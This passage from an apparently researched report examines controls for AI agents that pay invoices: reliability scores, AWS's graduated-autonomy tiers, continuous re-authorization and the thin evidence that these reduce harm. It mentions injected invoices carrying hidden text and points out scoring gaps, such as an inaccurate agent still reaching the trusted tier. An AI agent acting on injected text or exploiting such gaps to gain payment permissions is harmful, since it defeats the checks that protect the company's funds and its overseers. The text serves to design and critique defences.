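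Neither test invoice would change these values much. The hidden text has no effect on them until a check fails, and a single misread amount would lower the reader's reliability value from about 0.75 to 0.72. The system is designed for an agent that has become unreliable over many tasks, for example because its vendor replaced the model. It would also need labels on the data to stop the first injected invoice.

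### Permissions that grow and shrink

Under graduated autonomy, an agent gains permissions as its record improves and loses them as the record worsens. In the pattern AWS describes, each agent gets a score from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, efficiency 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance 20% each.

| Tier | Score | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list only |
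| Supervised | 41–70 | Write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with review of anomalies |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Full access, with checks afterwards |

Every agent starts on probation. To move up, its score must stay at least five points above the bottom of the next tier throughout a window of 50 actions, but it can move down immediately. The five-point margin stops an agent near a boundary from switching back and forth between tiers. When one agent delegates work to another, the action gets the lowest tier in the chain, which is the weakest-link rule applied to permissions.

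An agent with a safety score of zero and perfect scores on everything else would get 80 points and count as trusted. AWS therefore sets a separate minimum for safety. Accuracy has no such minimum in the published pattern, so an agent that gets half its tasks wrong could still reach 87.5 and execute payments. A window of 50 actions is also short, since even a perfect record over 50 invoices has a Wilson lower bound of only 0.929, which meets the threshold of 0.92 but not 0.99. The company would do better to keep a longer record for large payments and set a minimum for accuracy.

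A human reviewer can also distort the record. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) give an agent separate permissions for each skill. A person must approve every promotion, while demotion is automatic. They warn that a low rate of corrections may mean the reviewer has stopped looking carefully, and recommend occasionally planting known errors.

Permissions can change while an action is waiting. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives each version of an agent's permissions a number and checks that number again just before the action takes effect. If at noon the payer loses its right to make large payments, the system will reject a large payment that it approved at 11:55 and hasn't yet sent. An agent can regain permissions when new evidence supports them, but never beyond a limit set by a person or organisation.

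There is little evidence that graduated autonomy reduces harm. AWS reports no measurements. Weber and Taneja's pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition and had a language model judge the quality of the answers. It did not measure the effects of promotion and demotion. Shajari's tests confirmed that permissions shrink and recover as intended, but only in a simulated trading system. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people are significantly less willing to grant an agent permissions after it makes a mistake. This suggests that graduated autonomy matches how people already treat agents, but not that it reduces the number of payments that go wrong.
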